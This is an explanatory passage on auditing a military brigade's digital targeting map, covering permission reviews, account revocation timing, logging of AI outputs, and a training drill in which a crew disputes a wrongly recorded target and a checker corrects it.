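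A periodic review of permissions begins with a list of every account and what it can do in each application. The inspector compares the list with the current staff roster, looks for permissions that nobody has used in months, and checks whether anyone can enter an item in one application and confirm it in another. A manager then has to justify the remaining permissions. A manager who approves 400 permissions in ten minutes averages 1.5 seconds on each. One test of the manager's review is to add a plainly wrong permission to a dummy account and see whether the manager removes it.

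Administrators and inspectors may measure the time to revoke an account from different starting points. Suppose a crew loses a tablet at 01:00 and reports it at 06:00, and an administrator closes the account at 06:10. The administrator may report ten minutes, but an enemy could have used the tablet for over five hours. The measurement should end only when requests from the tablet fail in every module, because a session can stay open after its account is closed. An unannounced test at 03:00 will also show whether anyone answers the telephone at that hour.

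Sending test requests is the most direct way to check the access tiers. In the invented brigade's permission table, 40 of the 252 combinations of group, layer and action should succeed and 212 should fail. An inspector with a test account for each group can try them all in about four hours, at a minute each, or have a program repeat them after every software update. The inspector should then test requests that involve an expired mission, a location outside the crew's sector, and a checker confirming her own entry.

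Someone outside the unit should review the log, because people inside it may be reluctant to report a friend or a commander. The reviewer can check that a sample of changes on the map appears in the log, and that a sample of log entries matches changes on the map. If the reviewer also performs 60 actions of different kinds and finds all of them recorded, the share of such actions missing from the log is probably below 5%. The Army prototype that kept no record of users' actions would have failed this test.

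AI outputs need fuller records than ordinary edits do. Military Times reports that Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, told a congressional hearing in September that small changes in the input can give substantially different outputs, and that complex systems can make it hard to reconstruct a recommendation afterwards. The log should keep the actual output and the passages or images the model received, because running the model again a month later may produce a different answer.

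Public audits cover some of these controls. According to Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, the assessment that found no deviations in DELTA examined the system's architecture and protection mechanisms, and the company that carried it out wrote its own method. The ministry's announcement gives no figure for how many errors operators catch or how quickly administrators revoke an account.

### A drill that tests both controls

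Human checking and tiered access depend on each other most when a record is wrong and only one group can prove it. An inspector can set up this situation on a training copy of the brigade's map that is not connected to live weapons or orders.

1. The inspector adds a farm building listed as an enemy ammunition store, which a checker confirmed three weeks ago. An AI summary and a hand-typed artillery list repeat the entry.
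2. One drone crew receives a recorded video of families living in the building. Nobody else can see it until the crew uploads it.
3. The crew should open the entry, mark it as disputed and attach the video. Because this makes an attack less likely, the software should remove the building from the list of possible targets immediately.
4. A checker should open the video and correct the entry. The inspector then looks for the correction on every screen and list.
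5. Meanwhile, the inspector uses another crew's account, which plays the part of a captured tablet, to report that a minefield is clear. No image supports the report. A checker should refuse to confirm it, and an administrator should close the account once the crew reports the loss.
6. The inspector also asks for the names of informants from the crew's account and from an ally's. The software should refuse both requests.

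The false minefield report is essential. Without it, a unit could do well by accepting every correction that arrives.

Suppose the drill produces this timeline.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:00 | The crew sees the video |
| 10:04 | The crew disputes the entry and attaches the video |
| 10:29 | A checker opens the video |
| 10:31 | The checker corrects the map |
| 10:32 | The commander and the ally see the correction |
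| 10:50 | A new AI summary still mentions an ammunition store |
| 13:10 | Someone corrects the artillery list |

The check took only two minutes, so urging the checker to work faster would achieve little. The dispute waited 25 minutes in a queue, and the software should put disputes about possible targets at the front. The summary tool probably reused a saved answer or an old document. The artillery list was the worst failure, because it stayed wrong for more than two and a half hours after the map was right. Linking the list to the shared record would fix that better than reminding someone to retype it sooner.

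A commander who approved an attack on the building at 10:20 would have failed the drill if his screen showed the dispute. If it didn't, the fault would be mainly in the software. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, made a similar point at the September hearing: "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control." The inspector should save an image of the commander's screen at the moment of approval.

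In a second version, the evidence is an informant's report that only analysts may read. The crew and the commander should learn that the building may contain civilians, but not who reported it. This version is harder because an analyst who protects the source too carefully may leave the old entry in place.

Andreasen, writing for the Modern War Institute, recommends training with congested networks, conflicting classifications, decoys, compromised accounts and interrupted cloud access. He would measure how long a unit takes to reach a correct decision about an attack, how many times staff transfer data by hand and how good the target's history is. He gives no results from such training.

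A single success proves little, since even ten in a row would be compatible with a failure rate of up to about 26%. The unit should repeat the drill after any major change to the model, the network or the permissions. It should also use a different kind of record each time, because crews will soon learn to suspect records of farm buildings.
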